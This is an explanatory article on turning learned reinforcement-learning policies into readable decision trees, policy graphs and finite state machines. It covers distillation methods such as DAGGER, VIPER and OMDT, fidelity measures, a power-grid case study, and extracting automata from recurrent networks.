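# Abstracting learned policies into human-readable state machines and graphs

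## What does it mean to turn a learned policy into a readable machine?

Policy abstraction means building a small, readable model of how a trained agent behaves. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a video game or, more recently, a language model that works through a task with tools. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent can meet. The policy is now usually a neural network, and nobody can read a plan from its weights. Researchers therefore derive a simpler model from it, such as a decision tree or a finite state machine, and study that. The trained network is the original policy, and the simpler model is the abstraction. The idea predates modern deep learning. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern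 and Greydanus, 2018) cites work from 1993 that extracted state machines from networks trained to recognise formal languages.

### A delivery robot and its vocabulary

A network might control a robot that carries parcels around an office building. The *state* of the building at any moment consists of the robot's location, its remaining charge, and the position of every person. The network receives only an *observation*, the part of the state that the robot's camera and sensors supply. It then outputs an *action*, the state changes, and the robot receives a reward, such as 10 points for a delivery or a heavy penalty for bumping into someone. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states (or observations) and actions from one run.

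The usual mathematical model for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) defines a policy π as deterministic if it gives one action per state and stochastic if it gives a probability for each action. The *return* is the total reward of a run, which most methods discount as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a 10-point delivery three steps away counts for 7.29 points now.

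The *value function* V(s) is the return the robot can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy, so for a deterministic policy V(s) = Q(s, π(s)). Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a trained agent generally comes with such a function, because most training methods estimate one along the way. Suppose that in an empty corridor Q is 8 for driving on with the parcel and 7.2 for waiting a step, so the choice hardly matters. If someone is standing in front of the wheels, Q might be 6 for waiting and −40 for driving on. This is a *critical state*, one in which a wrong action lowers the expected return much more than it would in other states.

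An abstraction needs a coarser vocabulary than camera images and wheel speeds. Three *predicates*, or yes-or-no statements about the state, are enough here: the robot is carrying a parcel, its battery is low, and a person is nearby. They allow 2³ = 8 combinations, and each combination is an *abstract state*, a set of concrete states that the abstraction treats as one. An empty-handed robot with 15% charge beside the lift and one with 3% charge in the basement are in the same abstract state if nobody is nearby and both charges count as low.

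The robot's network keeps a memory from step to step, and after a person leaves, the robot waits one more step before it moves.

### One policy in four forms

A **decision tree** is a branching series of tests that ends in an action. In the robot's tree, if a person is nearby, the robot waits. Otherwise, if the battery is low, it drives to the charger. Otherwise, it delivers its parcel if it has one and fetches one if it does not. This form suits someone who wants to know which action the robot takes now, because the path down the tree is also the reason for the action. However, the tree cannot represent the robot's quirk of waiting on the first step after a person leaves. On that step, the three predicates have the same values as in a corridor that has been empty all morning, so the tree gives "deliver" even though the robot waits.

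A **Moore machine** can represent the quirk because it has memory. It is a finite state machine in which every state has a fixed output, here an action, and a transition function determines the next machine state from the current one and the latest observation. The robot needs five machine states: Fetch, Deliver, Charge, Wait and Clear. Any observation with a person in it leads to Wait. From Wait, the first observation without a person leads to Clear, whose output is also "wait". From Clear, the machine moves to Fetch, Deliver or Charge, depending on the battery and the parcel. Wait and Clear have the same output and differ only in what has just happened, so a reader needs this form to see what the agent remembers. A machine state is a state of the robot's memory, whereas an abstract state is a description of the world.

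A **Markov chain** leaves out the actions and keeps the probabilities of moving from one abstract state to the next while the robot follows its policy, so it is suited to predicting what happens next. A **policy graph** keeps the actions. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) build one from two distributions. P(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in abstract state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action then leads to state s′. The weight of an edge is the product of the two.

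The two forms are easiest to compare at a single node. Suppose that in recorded runs, when the abstract state is "carrying, battery fine, nobody nearby", the robot delivers on 90% of its steps and waits on the other 10%.

| Next abstract state | After "deliver" (policy graph) | After "wait" (policy graph) | Both together (Markov chain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 79% | 89% | 80% |
| A person is nearby | 10% | 10% | 10% |
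| The battery is low | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The parcel is gone | 10% | 0% | 9% |

One can calculate from the last column that the robot stays in this abstract state for five steps on average (1 divided by 0.2) and that half of its departures happen because a person turns up. One can't predict this from a tree or a Moore machine alone, since neither describes how the building responds to the robot.

A reader can use the policy graph to find out when the robot takes a given action. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system on this pattern, in which robots respond to general and targeted queries from the people working with them. To find out when the delivery robot waits, one collects the nodes where "wait" has a high probability and describes them in predicates, which gives "when a person is nearby". This description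 does not account for the 10% in the table, and here the graph can mislead. The robot hesitates on exactly one step after each encounter, but the predicates do not record encounters, so it appears to hesitate at random in empty corridors. The Markov chain has a related fault. It puts the probability of a delivery on that extra waiting step at 9%, when the true probability is zero. Topin and Veloso knowingly accept this sort of error. They assume that the next abstract state depends only on the current one, and a transition probability in their model is an average over the concrete states inside the node.

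Researchers name their models more loosely than these four headings suggest. For example, Topin and Veloso call their model an Abstract Policy Graph, though each node has a single action and the result is a Markov chain.

### Explaining, replacing, verifying

Papers on these methods have at least three different aims, and often more than one at once.

*Explaining* the original policy means learning about the network that will go on making the decisions, so the abstraction has to copy the network's mistakes as well as its successes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would make the original unnecessary. She allows an exception for cases where the original was already interpretable, and this does seem to occur. For the video game Pong, Koul and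 colleagues extracted a machine with three memory states and ten distinct observations that plays perfectly, although a neural network still has to turn the screen image into one of the ten observations.

*Replacing* the policy means running the simpler model instead of the network. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy (2025)* describes practitioners who choose a tree or a short program even when it collects less reward. Hardware can also be a reason, since small microcontrollers may not support a deep network, as Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) note in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*. A replacement is judged by its return. Avoiding the network's mistakes therefore makes a tree a better controller, even though it also makes the tree a less accurate description of the network. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by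 Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) derived about 40,000 simpler policies from trained networks and found that greater interpretability did sometimes raise performance.

To *verify* a policy is to prove that it has some property, such as never hitting a person. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) chose decision trees mainly because existing tools can verify a tree far more efficiently than a deep network. They use the tree itself as the controller, so their proofs apply to the deployed policy. The proofs would not cover the original network if someone deployed that instead.

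The robot's four forms belong to a much larger field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers, published up to 2024, by what they explain (a whole policy, one sequence of behaviour or a single action) and how they explain it. The most common approach to explaining a whole policy is to use an interpretable policy, as 88 works do. Of these, 54 train a readable policy from the start and 34 fit a simpler stand-in, which the survey calls a surrogate, to an opaque policy. Seventeen of the surrogates are decision trees and nine are graphs, including Moore machines. Other approaches include selecting a few revealing clips of the agent at work and measuring how much each input feature contributes to a decision. The boundaries between categories are not sharp, and the survey puts Hayes and Shah's system with methods that make the environment readable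 rather than with the other graphs.

### From outside the network or from inside it

Some abstractions can be built from behaviour alone. The method of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues needs only observations of what the agent did and what state followed, not its program or reward function, so an outside auditor could use it on a closed system. *Automata from Agent Traces (2026)* similarly turns language-model agents' logs of messages and tool calls into a state machine. At the coarsest level of description, the machine for an airline's customer-service agent has six states. Distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate the original policy's choices, often requires slightly more access, since many versions query the network for its action in new states. Topin and Veloso also use the agent's value function to decide which concrete states belong together.

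Koul and colleagues trained small additional networks to compress the original network's continuous memory and observation features into codes made of −1, 0 and +1, then inserted these small networks into the original. The states of the resulting machine are the distinct memory codes that appear when the modified network runs. They objected that in earlier work on state machines, the machine was fitted separately and so was only a proxy for the network.

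The objection has force because two models can make the same choices through different computations. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so an "explanation" that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately and still misdescribe the computation. The same could happen with the delivery robot. If the corridor lamps come on whenever somebody approaches, the network may be reacting to the lamps, and a tree that tests "person nearby" will match it until a bulb fails. A machine built from the network's own memory is less prone to this error, but its states are unnamed strings of codes, and a person still has to work out what each one means.

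### Fidelity, and two doubts

The standard measure of a good copy is *fidelity*, the share of tested states in which the abstraction picks the same action as the original policy:

fidelity = (tested states where both choose the same action) ÷ (all tested states)

In the abstract state of the table, the robot's tree has a fidelity of 90% because it misses only the extra waiting step. Rudin uses the same figure to warn that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. Whether those errors matter depends on which states they occur in, which the fidelity figure does not show, and on where the tested states came from. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) caution in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that an imitating model learns only from the situations in its examples and may fail in new ones. Fidelity is therefore one measure among several, and Qian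 and colleagues report it separately from return.

One doubt about abstracting policies is whether a model simple enough to read can also be reliable. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expect a trade-off between interpretability and reliability. Deproost and colleagues observe that surrogate models tend to grow large, which defeats their purpose. They add that a policy may be simple across most of its range and complicated in a few regions, so a model of one fixed size is too big in some places and too small in others. There is also no agreed measure of how much harder a model becomes to read as it grows. Kohler and colleagues found no clear definition of interpretability in the field, and they cite the argument that a very deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

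The readable machine may also omit rare but important behaviour. Suppose the robot drives on towards a person on one step in 10,000, because of some odd combination of glare and low charge. A tree that lacks this branch and is right everywhere else has a fidelity of 99.99%. The extraction procedure in *Automata from Agent Traces* goes further and deletes any transition that occurs only once in the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state. This is sensible for most readers, but it may remove the only evidence of the rare failure that a safety reviewer is looking for.

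## How is a neural policy distilled into a decision tree?

Distillation trains a decision tree to imitate the neural policy. One runs the network, records each state and the action the network chose there, and fits a classification tree to these pairs, with the state's features as the input and the action as the label. The fitting is routine, and most of the research concerns which states to record and how much weight to give each one.

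### Growing a tree from recorded choices

The standard fitting procedure is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984. It starts with all recorded pairs in one node and tries every test of the form "feature j is at most c". It keeps the test that best separates the actions, sends each pair down the left or right branch, and repeats the search inside each branch. A branch stops growing when it contains only one action or when the tree reaches a size limit. Each final node, or leaf, outputs its most common action.

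"Best separates" needs a formula. The plainest candidate, which Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, set out, is the reduction in error:

reduction = E(node) − (N_left ÷ N) × E(left) − (N_right ÷ N) × E(right)

Here N is the number of pairs in a node, and E is the share of them whose action differs from the node's most common one. Suppose the delivery robot's log has 100 states, and the network waits in 30 of them and drives on in 70. A tree with no tests would always drive on and be wrong 30% of the time. The test "nearest person within two metres" splits the log into one node with 24 waits and 1 drive, and another with 6 waits and 69 drives. Seven errors remain, so the test reduces the error rate by 23 percentage points.

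This formula can miss uncommon actions. Suppose the network waits in only 10 of the 100 states, and a test puts those 10 in one half of the data with 40 drives. "Drive on" is still the most common action in both halves, so the error stays at 10% and the reduction is zero, even though the other half now contains only drives. Li and colleagues point out that the choice of test can then become arbitrary. Practical versions therefore measure how mixed the actions in a node are. CART usually uses the Gini impurity, which is the probability that two random draws from the node have different actions. In this example, the average impurity falls from 0.18 to 0.16.

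If the action is continuous, such as a motor's force, each leaf holds an average instead, so the tree turns a smooth output into a fixed set of levels. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a small study of a cart that balances a pole, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) fitted a tree at most seven tests deep. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 trials, but it did so by rapidly flipping the direction of the force, whereas the network pushed smoothly. They also had to supply a hand-made feature that combined the pole's angle with its speed of rotation, because each test in a tree reads only one feature.

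### Why plain imitation fails

A tree can be accurate on the states the network visits and still be a poor controller, because the tree's own actions determine which states come next. If the network always keeps the robot in the middle of the corridor, the tree's training data has no examples of the robot scraping along the wall. One steering error by the tree may take the robot there. The leaf that handles this state was fitted to quite different states, so a second error is likely.

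Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a number on the damage. Let a run last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. If the student disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states that the *expert* visits, then

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T arises because the student has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil every remaining step. With T = 200 and ε = 0.1%, the student would make only 0.2 mistakes per run on average if it stayed on the expert's path, but the extra cost can reach 40. This quadratic growth does occur in some problems.

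More demonstrations do not help if they are all alike. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to copy a human driver on a floating track in the racing game Super Tux Kart. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the driver's laps were similar and contained few recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., their controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a good distance, so the data had no examples of jumping from right next to an obstacle.

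Their remedy, DAGGER (Dataset Aggregation), obtains the missing examples by putting the student in control:

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and fit a first student to them.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches, including those its mistakes lead to.
3. Find out which action the expert would have taken in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new student to the whole collection.
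5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the student that does best in validation.

Step 3 is laborious with a human expert, but with a network it takes only one query per state. After 15 rounds, DAGGER produced a controller that never fell off the kart track.

The guarantee improves as well. For DAGGER,

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

where ε now refers to states that the *students* visit, and u is the largest increase in future cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows with T instead of T². When a single error is fatal, however, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for plain imitation. The other condition is that ε must be small, which requires a student capable of representing the expert's choices. A very small tree often is not.

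### How VIPER weights the states

DAGGER treats all disagreements between the tree and the network equally, even though the network's Q-function, if it has one, estimates how much reward each one would lose. VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction), an algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, uses these estimates.

Each round of VIPER begins as in DAGGER. It runs the current policy (the network itself in the first round, and the latest tree after that) for M trajectories, labels every visited state with the network's action, and adds the pairs to the collection. It then draws a fresh training set from the collection, in which the chance of drawing a state is proportional to

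weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

In each round, CART fits a tree to the sampled data. After N rounds, VIPER returns the tree that performs best in cross-validation. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 trajectories each.

A state's weight is the return that the worst possible action would lose. With the delivery robot's Q-values, the weight is 8 − 7.2 = 0.8 in the empty corridor and 6 − (−40) = 46 with a person in front of the wheels. VIPER therefore samples the state with the person 57.5 times as often, so CART will include a test for people even if they seldom appear. CART needs no modification because the sampling applies the weights.

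Some networks have no Q-function, notably those trained by policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly. For these, Bastani and colleagues replace Q(s, a) with the logarithm of the network's probability for the action. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead uses the gap between the network's raw scores for its top two actions. Both substitutes measure how strongly the network favours one action over others, which may differ from how harmful a mistake would be. A network that has not learned to avoid a certain kind of collision could score its actions almost equally just before one, and the state would then get a low weight.

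### What the theory covers

Bastani and colleagues prove their bound for Q-DAGGER, which is DAGGER with the weighted loss:

J(student) ≤ J(network) + Tε + a constant

This bound holds with high probability after enough rounds. It has no factor u because ε already multiplies each disagreement by the weight of the state where it occurs, whereas DAGGER's bound multiplies every disagreement by u, the largest weight of any state.

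In a 100-step robot run, one step is an encounter with a person and the other 99 are ordinary. A tree that errs only on two ordinary steps loses at most 1.6 in return. Ignoring constants, the weighted bound for this tree is 1.6, while DAGGER's is 2 × 46 = 92. A second tree errs only at the encounter, where it drives into the person and loses 46. Both bounds give 46 for the second tree, so DAGGER's bound ranks it above the first even though it loses far more return.

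The proof requires a loss that is convex in the student's parameters, which decision trees do not have. VIPER combines the weighting with CART, so the theorem does not guarantee the performance of its trees. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that VIPER is a heuristic.

They also constructed an example (their Theorem 2.3) in which counting disagreements leads to the wrong policy. In one version, an agent starts at cell 0 of a corridor whose cells run from −9 to 9, and the run lasts 30 steps. Cell 9 gives a reward of 29.5. Cell −9 gives no reward, but from cell −8 the agent can step down to a reward of 30. The best policy is therefore to walk left to cell −8 and step down. The student, however, can only be "always left" or "always right".

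| Student | Cells on its path where it disagrees with the best policy | Return | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 of 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Always right | 9 of 10 | 29.5 | 0.5 |

The "always left" policy has a fidelity of 90% but earns no reward, because its one error is at the only cell that matters. Bastani and colleagues' underlying loss is V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the action the student takes. This loss ranks the two policies correctly because its sum over a run equals the return lost.

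VIPER's weight is cruder than this loss because it measures the reward lost by taking the worst action in a state, not the student's own action. In the corridor, an illegal move ends the run with no reward, so the weight is 30 at every cell where either student goes wrong. The weighted disagreements total 30 for always left and 270 for always right, so minimizing them selects always left, the worse policy. The theorem therefore supports the general idea of weighting mistakes by lost reward more than it supports VIPER's particular weight.

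Li and colleagues address this weakness by assigning each action its own loss. They also fit the tree only to states from the network's own runs, because the states that DAGGER adds may never occur under the network and yet affect the tree's structure. On three simple control tasks, variants of their method had the highest return in 15 of 18 settings, though the version of VIPER in this comparison was also trained without the states DAGGER adds. In Pong, omitting those states lowered VIPER's score from a perfect 21 to −7.6. Li and colleagues' method did about as well as full VIPER in Pong, and the distribution of states its tree visited was much closer to the network's (a distance of 0.09, against 0.34 for VIPER).

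That difference matters to someone who wants an explanation, because "always right" is a good replacement for the best policy in the corridor but describes it very poorly.

### How large the trees become

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with plain DAGGER on Pong. They gave the trees a few numbers, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, instead of screen images. The score is rounds won minus rounds lost, out of 21.

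| Score to reach | Nodes needed with VIPER | Nodes needed with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

The weighting makes a perfect tree about ten times smaller. Even so, gaining the last point increases VIPER's tree from 127 nodes to 769.

Other tasks need trees of very different sizes. A tree with three nodes, one test and two leaves, is enough to balance a pole on a cart. A tree of 31 nodes plays a toy version of Pong perfectly in simulation, although a formal check later found a starting position from which it could lose. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous forces, the tree earned a return close to the network's (4,014 against 4,189), but it had 9,757 nodes. Almost 4,900 of those were leaves, too many for anyone to read the tree as a whole.

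Smaller trees fall short on such tasks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves, and its trees matched the network's return in most environments but had much lower returns in half-cheetah and the similar Walker2D. Trees can also fall short on tasks that look simple. *DiPRL* (2026) used VIPER on networks trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common policy-gradient method. The trees scored 0.55 against the network's 0.97 in DoorKey, a grid puzzle with a locked door, and 164 against 283 in a moon-landing task. In the pruning study, however, the moon-landing tree did much better than its teacher network, possibly because that network was overfitted. The gap between a tree and its network therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

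### Several agents at once

When several agents act together, the right action for one depends on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to this case in two ways. The simpler method, IVIPER, distils one agent at a time, treating the others as part of the environment and leaving their networks in place. This is suitable if only one agent needs a readable policy. But if every agent receives a tree, each tree has been fitted to networks that the other agents no longer use.

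MAVIPER trains the trees jointly. It collects states while all the agents act on their current trees, and it weights each state for an agent by the loss from that agent's worst action, averaged over what the others might do. It then grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before each new split, MAVIPER predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each recorded state and drops the states in which too few trees would choose the same action as their networks. The idea is that one agent's correct action is of little use if its partners choose the wrong ones.

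The benefit is clearest in a game where two defenders must cover two targets and an adversary does not know which is real. With trees of depth 4 and a range of adversaries, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes and MAVIPER's in 77%. MAVIPER did better because, in their trees, its defenders mostly tested features of different targets, while both of IVIPER's defenders concentrated on the real one, which left the other uncovered and could reveal which was real. Removing the joint prediction and the new weighting one at a time showed that both contributed to the improvement.

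When only one agent switched to a tree of depth 6, MAVIPER kept at least 75% of the networks' performance in all three test environments. Joint training makes sense for Milani and colleagues because they intend to deploy the trees. It is less helpful for explaining the original networks, since each tree is adapted to work with other trees and may differ from its network for that reason alone.

### Optimising a small tree directly

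If the tree will replace the network, one can also skip the network and search directly for the tree that collects the most reward. Vos and Verwer (2023) do this with OMDT, introduced in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*. OMDT treats the task as an optimisation problem whose main unknowns are x(s, a), the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The solver maximises the total of x(s, a) × reward under two sets of constraints. The first makes the visits consistent with the task's transition probabilities, so that the agent leaves each state as often as it enters it. The second sets x(s, a) to zero unless a tree of the permitted size outputs a in s. The solver also computes an upper limit on the reward any such tree could collect, so it can sometimes prove that it has found the best one.

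OMDT and VIPER were compared on 13 small tasks, using trees of depth 3, which have at most eight leaves. VIPER learned from the exact optimal policy and exact Q-values, so a weak teacher cannot explain any case where it scored lower than OMDT. In the scores below, a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy, with no size limit, gets 1.

| Task | VIPER | OMDT after 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 grid | 0.19 | 0.68 |
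| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT was better on eight of the 13 tasks, equal on three and worse on two. The XOR task shows a weakness of CART, which chooses one test at a time. The correct action depends on two features in combination, so neither looks useful when tested alone.

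Imitation can waste a small tree's leaves on states the tree never reaches. This happened in Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. The optimal policy often goes through the right-hand side, but a tree with eight leaves cannot represent that policy. VIPER still used leaves for the right-hand side, which its tree never reached when controlling the agent, and had too few left to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT used its leaves for the states its own agent visited. Vos and Verwer conclude that more running time would not fix VIPER's problem, because the theory behind imitation assumes a student as expressive as its teacher.

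OMDT, which optimises the tree directly, needs the complete transition probabilities of the task, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator. OMDT also failed to prove optimality within two hours on six of the 13 tasks. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into smaller steps that alternate between evaluating the current tree and finding a better one. The paper tests this method on tasks with up to 7,958 states but does not compare it with VIPER. When started from a quick OMDT solution, SPOT did better than an hour-long OMDT run on five of nine tasks, in one case by a wide margin, and worse on three. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents DTPO, which trains small trees with policy gradients. Its trees performed competitively with extracted ones, but DTPO can get stuck in local optima.

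These trees were not derived from a network, so they do not describe one. In a three-dimensional navigation task, Vos and Verwer found that a tree with seven tests achieved the same return as an exact copy of the optimal policy, which needed 68. This is evidence that the task has a simple solution.

### A power-grid controller

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) applied distillation to a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. A controller can relieve an overloaded line by changing how equipment is connected inside a substation, which redirects the flow of power. It can take one of 219 such actions every five minutes, and an episode lasts up to three weeks.

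They trained a network with PPO and then recorded states in which at least one line was carrying more than 85% of its limit. This filter keeps quiet periods from dominating the data, which is similar to the purpose of VIPER's weight, but it uses a fixed engineering threshold instead of a Q-function. They did not use a DAGGER loop. For each recorded state, they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities as labels. They then fitted a single tree with at most 100 leaves and a random forest, in which 100 trees vote.

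| | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 199 | 190,628 |
| Agreement with the network's first choice | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Top-three agreement | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Mean reward (network: 4,530) | 5,584 | 5,581 |
| Episodes of 100 that lasted three weeks (network: 37) | 59 | 59 |

The first agreement figure is ordinary fidelity. Top-three agreement is a looser test, and Dmitruka and Freivalds's description of it allows two readings. Either the tree's action was among the three that the network considered most probable, or the network's first choice was among the three that the tree ranked highest. On the first reading, most of the tree's mismatches were the network's second or third choices, which is reassuring only if those choices were good, and a third-ranked action may have had a tiny probability. On the second reading, the tree ranked the network's action in its top three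 but did not choose it, and a controller can carry out only one action per step. The score is also easier to achieve than it looks, because two of the 219 actions dominated the network's behaviour and a top three that always included both would often be right. The tree's output is similarly concentrated, with one leaf that covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action.

The forest agreed less with the network than the tree did, despite having almost a thousand times as many nodes. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the random labels are the likely reason. If the network gives action A a probability of 60% and action B 40% in a group of similar states, a leaf that pools a thousand labels from the group will almost certainly have the network's first choice, A, as its most common action. A leaf with only three labels will have B in the majority about 35% of the time. The 100-leaf tree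 has to pool many states, whereas the forest's trees have about 950 leaves each and can fit random variation in the labels. Voting removes only part of this error, because all the trees learn from the same noisy labels. The explanation is plausible but untested. Fitting both models to the network's first choices would test it.

The tree and the forest performed almost identically in control despite the 15-point difference in agreement, and both outlasted the network. They may have done so partly because the network was not fully trained and still chose its actions with some randomness, while the tree and the forest always gave the same action in the same state. In one episode, though, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, and Dmitruka and Freivalds describe it as a candidate controller that would need independent safeguards.

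The tree is less convincing as an explanation of the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured how much each model depended on each input by shuffling that input's values. The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the substations were connected. An operator who read the tree would learn switching rules that work in this simulator, but would get the wrong idea of what the network responds to.

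## How is a network with memory turned into a finite state machine?

The delivery robot's extra wait showed that a decision tree over the current observation cannot describe a policy that remembers. The memory may have to last much longer than one step. Suppose a receptionist tells the robot "third floor", and a minute later the robot has to press the right button in the lift. The inside of the lift looks the same whatever the destination, so the tree would always press the same button. Adding the last ten observations to the tree's inputs would help only if the lift arrived within ten steps.

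Networks for such tasks are usually *recurrent*, meaning they carry a list of numbers, the hidden state h, from one step to the next. At each step, the network extracts features f_t from the observation, computes a new hidden state h_t = δ(h_{t−1}, f_t), and chooses the action π(h_t). A Moore machine works the same way, but its sets of machine states, observation symbols and actions are finite. Its δ is a table that gives the next machine state for each state and symbol pair, and its π is a list with one action per state. The delivery robot's machine has five states, and its three predicates give eight observation symbols, so the table has 40 cells.

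Some policies cannot be represented by a finite state machine. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, sets out the classical test, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. It concerns machines that accept or reject strings of symbols, but the same reasoning works for actions. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation leads to the same result after either one. A finite machine exists exactly when equivalent histories form a finite number of groups, and the smallest machine has one state per group. No finite machine can describe a robot that must return as many trays as it has collected, with no upper limit, because it would need a separate state for each number of trays.

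The most direct method is to treat the network's hidden states as the states of the machine. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) does this for a network that tracks whether it has received an odd number of 1s. The method follows the hidden state through every input sequence and merges two hidden states when they become indistinguishable. In larger networks hidden states seldom coincide like this, so the method needs a rule for which ones to treat as the same. An early rule was to divide the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) tried this with only two intervals per number. The networks had hidden states of at least 50 numbers, so the rule divided the possible hidden states into at least 2⁵⁰ cells. After 1,000 seconds, the unfinished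 machines often had over 60,000 states.

### Rounding the memory with a quantized bottleneck

Koul and colleagues train small networks to do the rounding. Their method, quantized bottleneck insertion, has six steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its features f and hidden states h.
2. Train two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the hidden states. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here every unit of the code must be −1, 0 or +1.
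3. Insert the autoencoders into the policy, so that the features and the hidden state must pass through the codes on their way to the next computation.
4. If the policy now performs worse, fine-tune the modified network until its action probabilities match those of the original.
5. Run the modified network and list every code that appears. Each distinct memory code becomes a machine state, each distinct feature code becomes an observation symbol, and the recorded transitions fill in the table.
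6. Minimise the machine by merging states that are interchangeable.

Step 2 is difficult to train because training adjusts a network by following slopes, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Koul and colleagues therefore ignore the rounding when they compute the slopes, a method called the straight-through estimator. They also pass each code unit through the function 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around x = 0. With an ordinary tanh, which is steep there, few values would fall near zero and the middle code would rarely occur.

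The codes allow far more states than the policy uses. A memory code of 64 units has 3⁶⁴ possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁰, but only about 380 of them appeared in Pong.

Minimisation then merges interchangeable states. Two states are interchangeable if they output the same action and every observation takes them to the same state or to interchangeable states. Suppose the delivery robot's network has one memory code for "person on the left" and another for "person on the right". Both output "wait" and lead to the same states, so they merge. Wait and Clear also have the same output, but they stay separate because, if nobody is nearby on the next step, Wait leads to another "wait" and Clear leads to "deliver".

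The transition table has a gap wherever a combination of state and observation never occurred in the recorded runs. Koul and colleagues minimised the machine with a procedure that Paull and Unger published in 1959 for tables with such gaps. The procedure can fill the gaps in whatever way lets more states merge, so the small machine's response to an unrecorded combination may not reflect what the network would do.

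### Tests with known answers

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks where they knew the correct machine. In *Mode Counter*, the environment switches between four hidden modes, and the agent must choose the action that fits the current one. In the Amnesia version, the current observation is enough to do this. In Blind, the observations are useless and the agent has to count steps. Tracker requires both observation and counting. For each version, they extracted four machines, each with a different combination of code sizes, and 11 of the 12 were the smallest correct machine. These had 4 states for Amnesia and 10 each for Blind and Tracker. The machines' structure also showed how each policy used its memory. In the Amnesia machine, each observation leads to the same state regardless of the current state, and the Blind machine has only one observation symbol.

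The second test used the Tomita grammars, a long-standing benchmark of seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. With codes of 16 units, the method recovered the known smallest machine for six of the seven. The exception was grammar 6, which accepts a string if its counts of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three. The extracted machine for this grammar had 11 states, although three are enough.

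The network for grammar 6 was itself only 99% accurate, and in the other failures, too, the machine was slightly inaccurate and much too large. The one incorrect Tracker machine was 98% accurate and had 50 states instead of 10. For grammar 5, codes of 8 units gave a machine with 115 states and 96% accuracy, while codes of 16 units gave the correct four states. A machine has to represent the network's mistakes (or those introduced by rounding) as well as its rule, and mistakes without a pattern take many states to represent. An unexpectedly large machine may therefore mean that the network learned a simple rule imperfectly.

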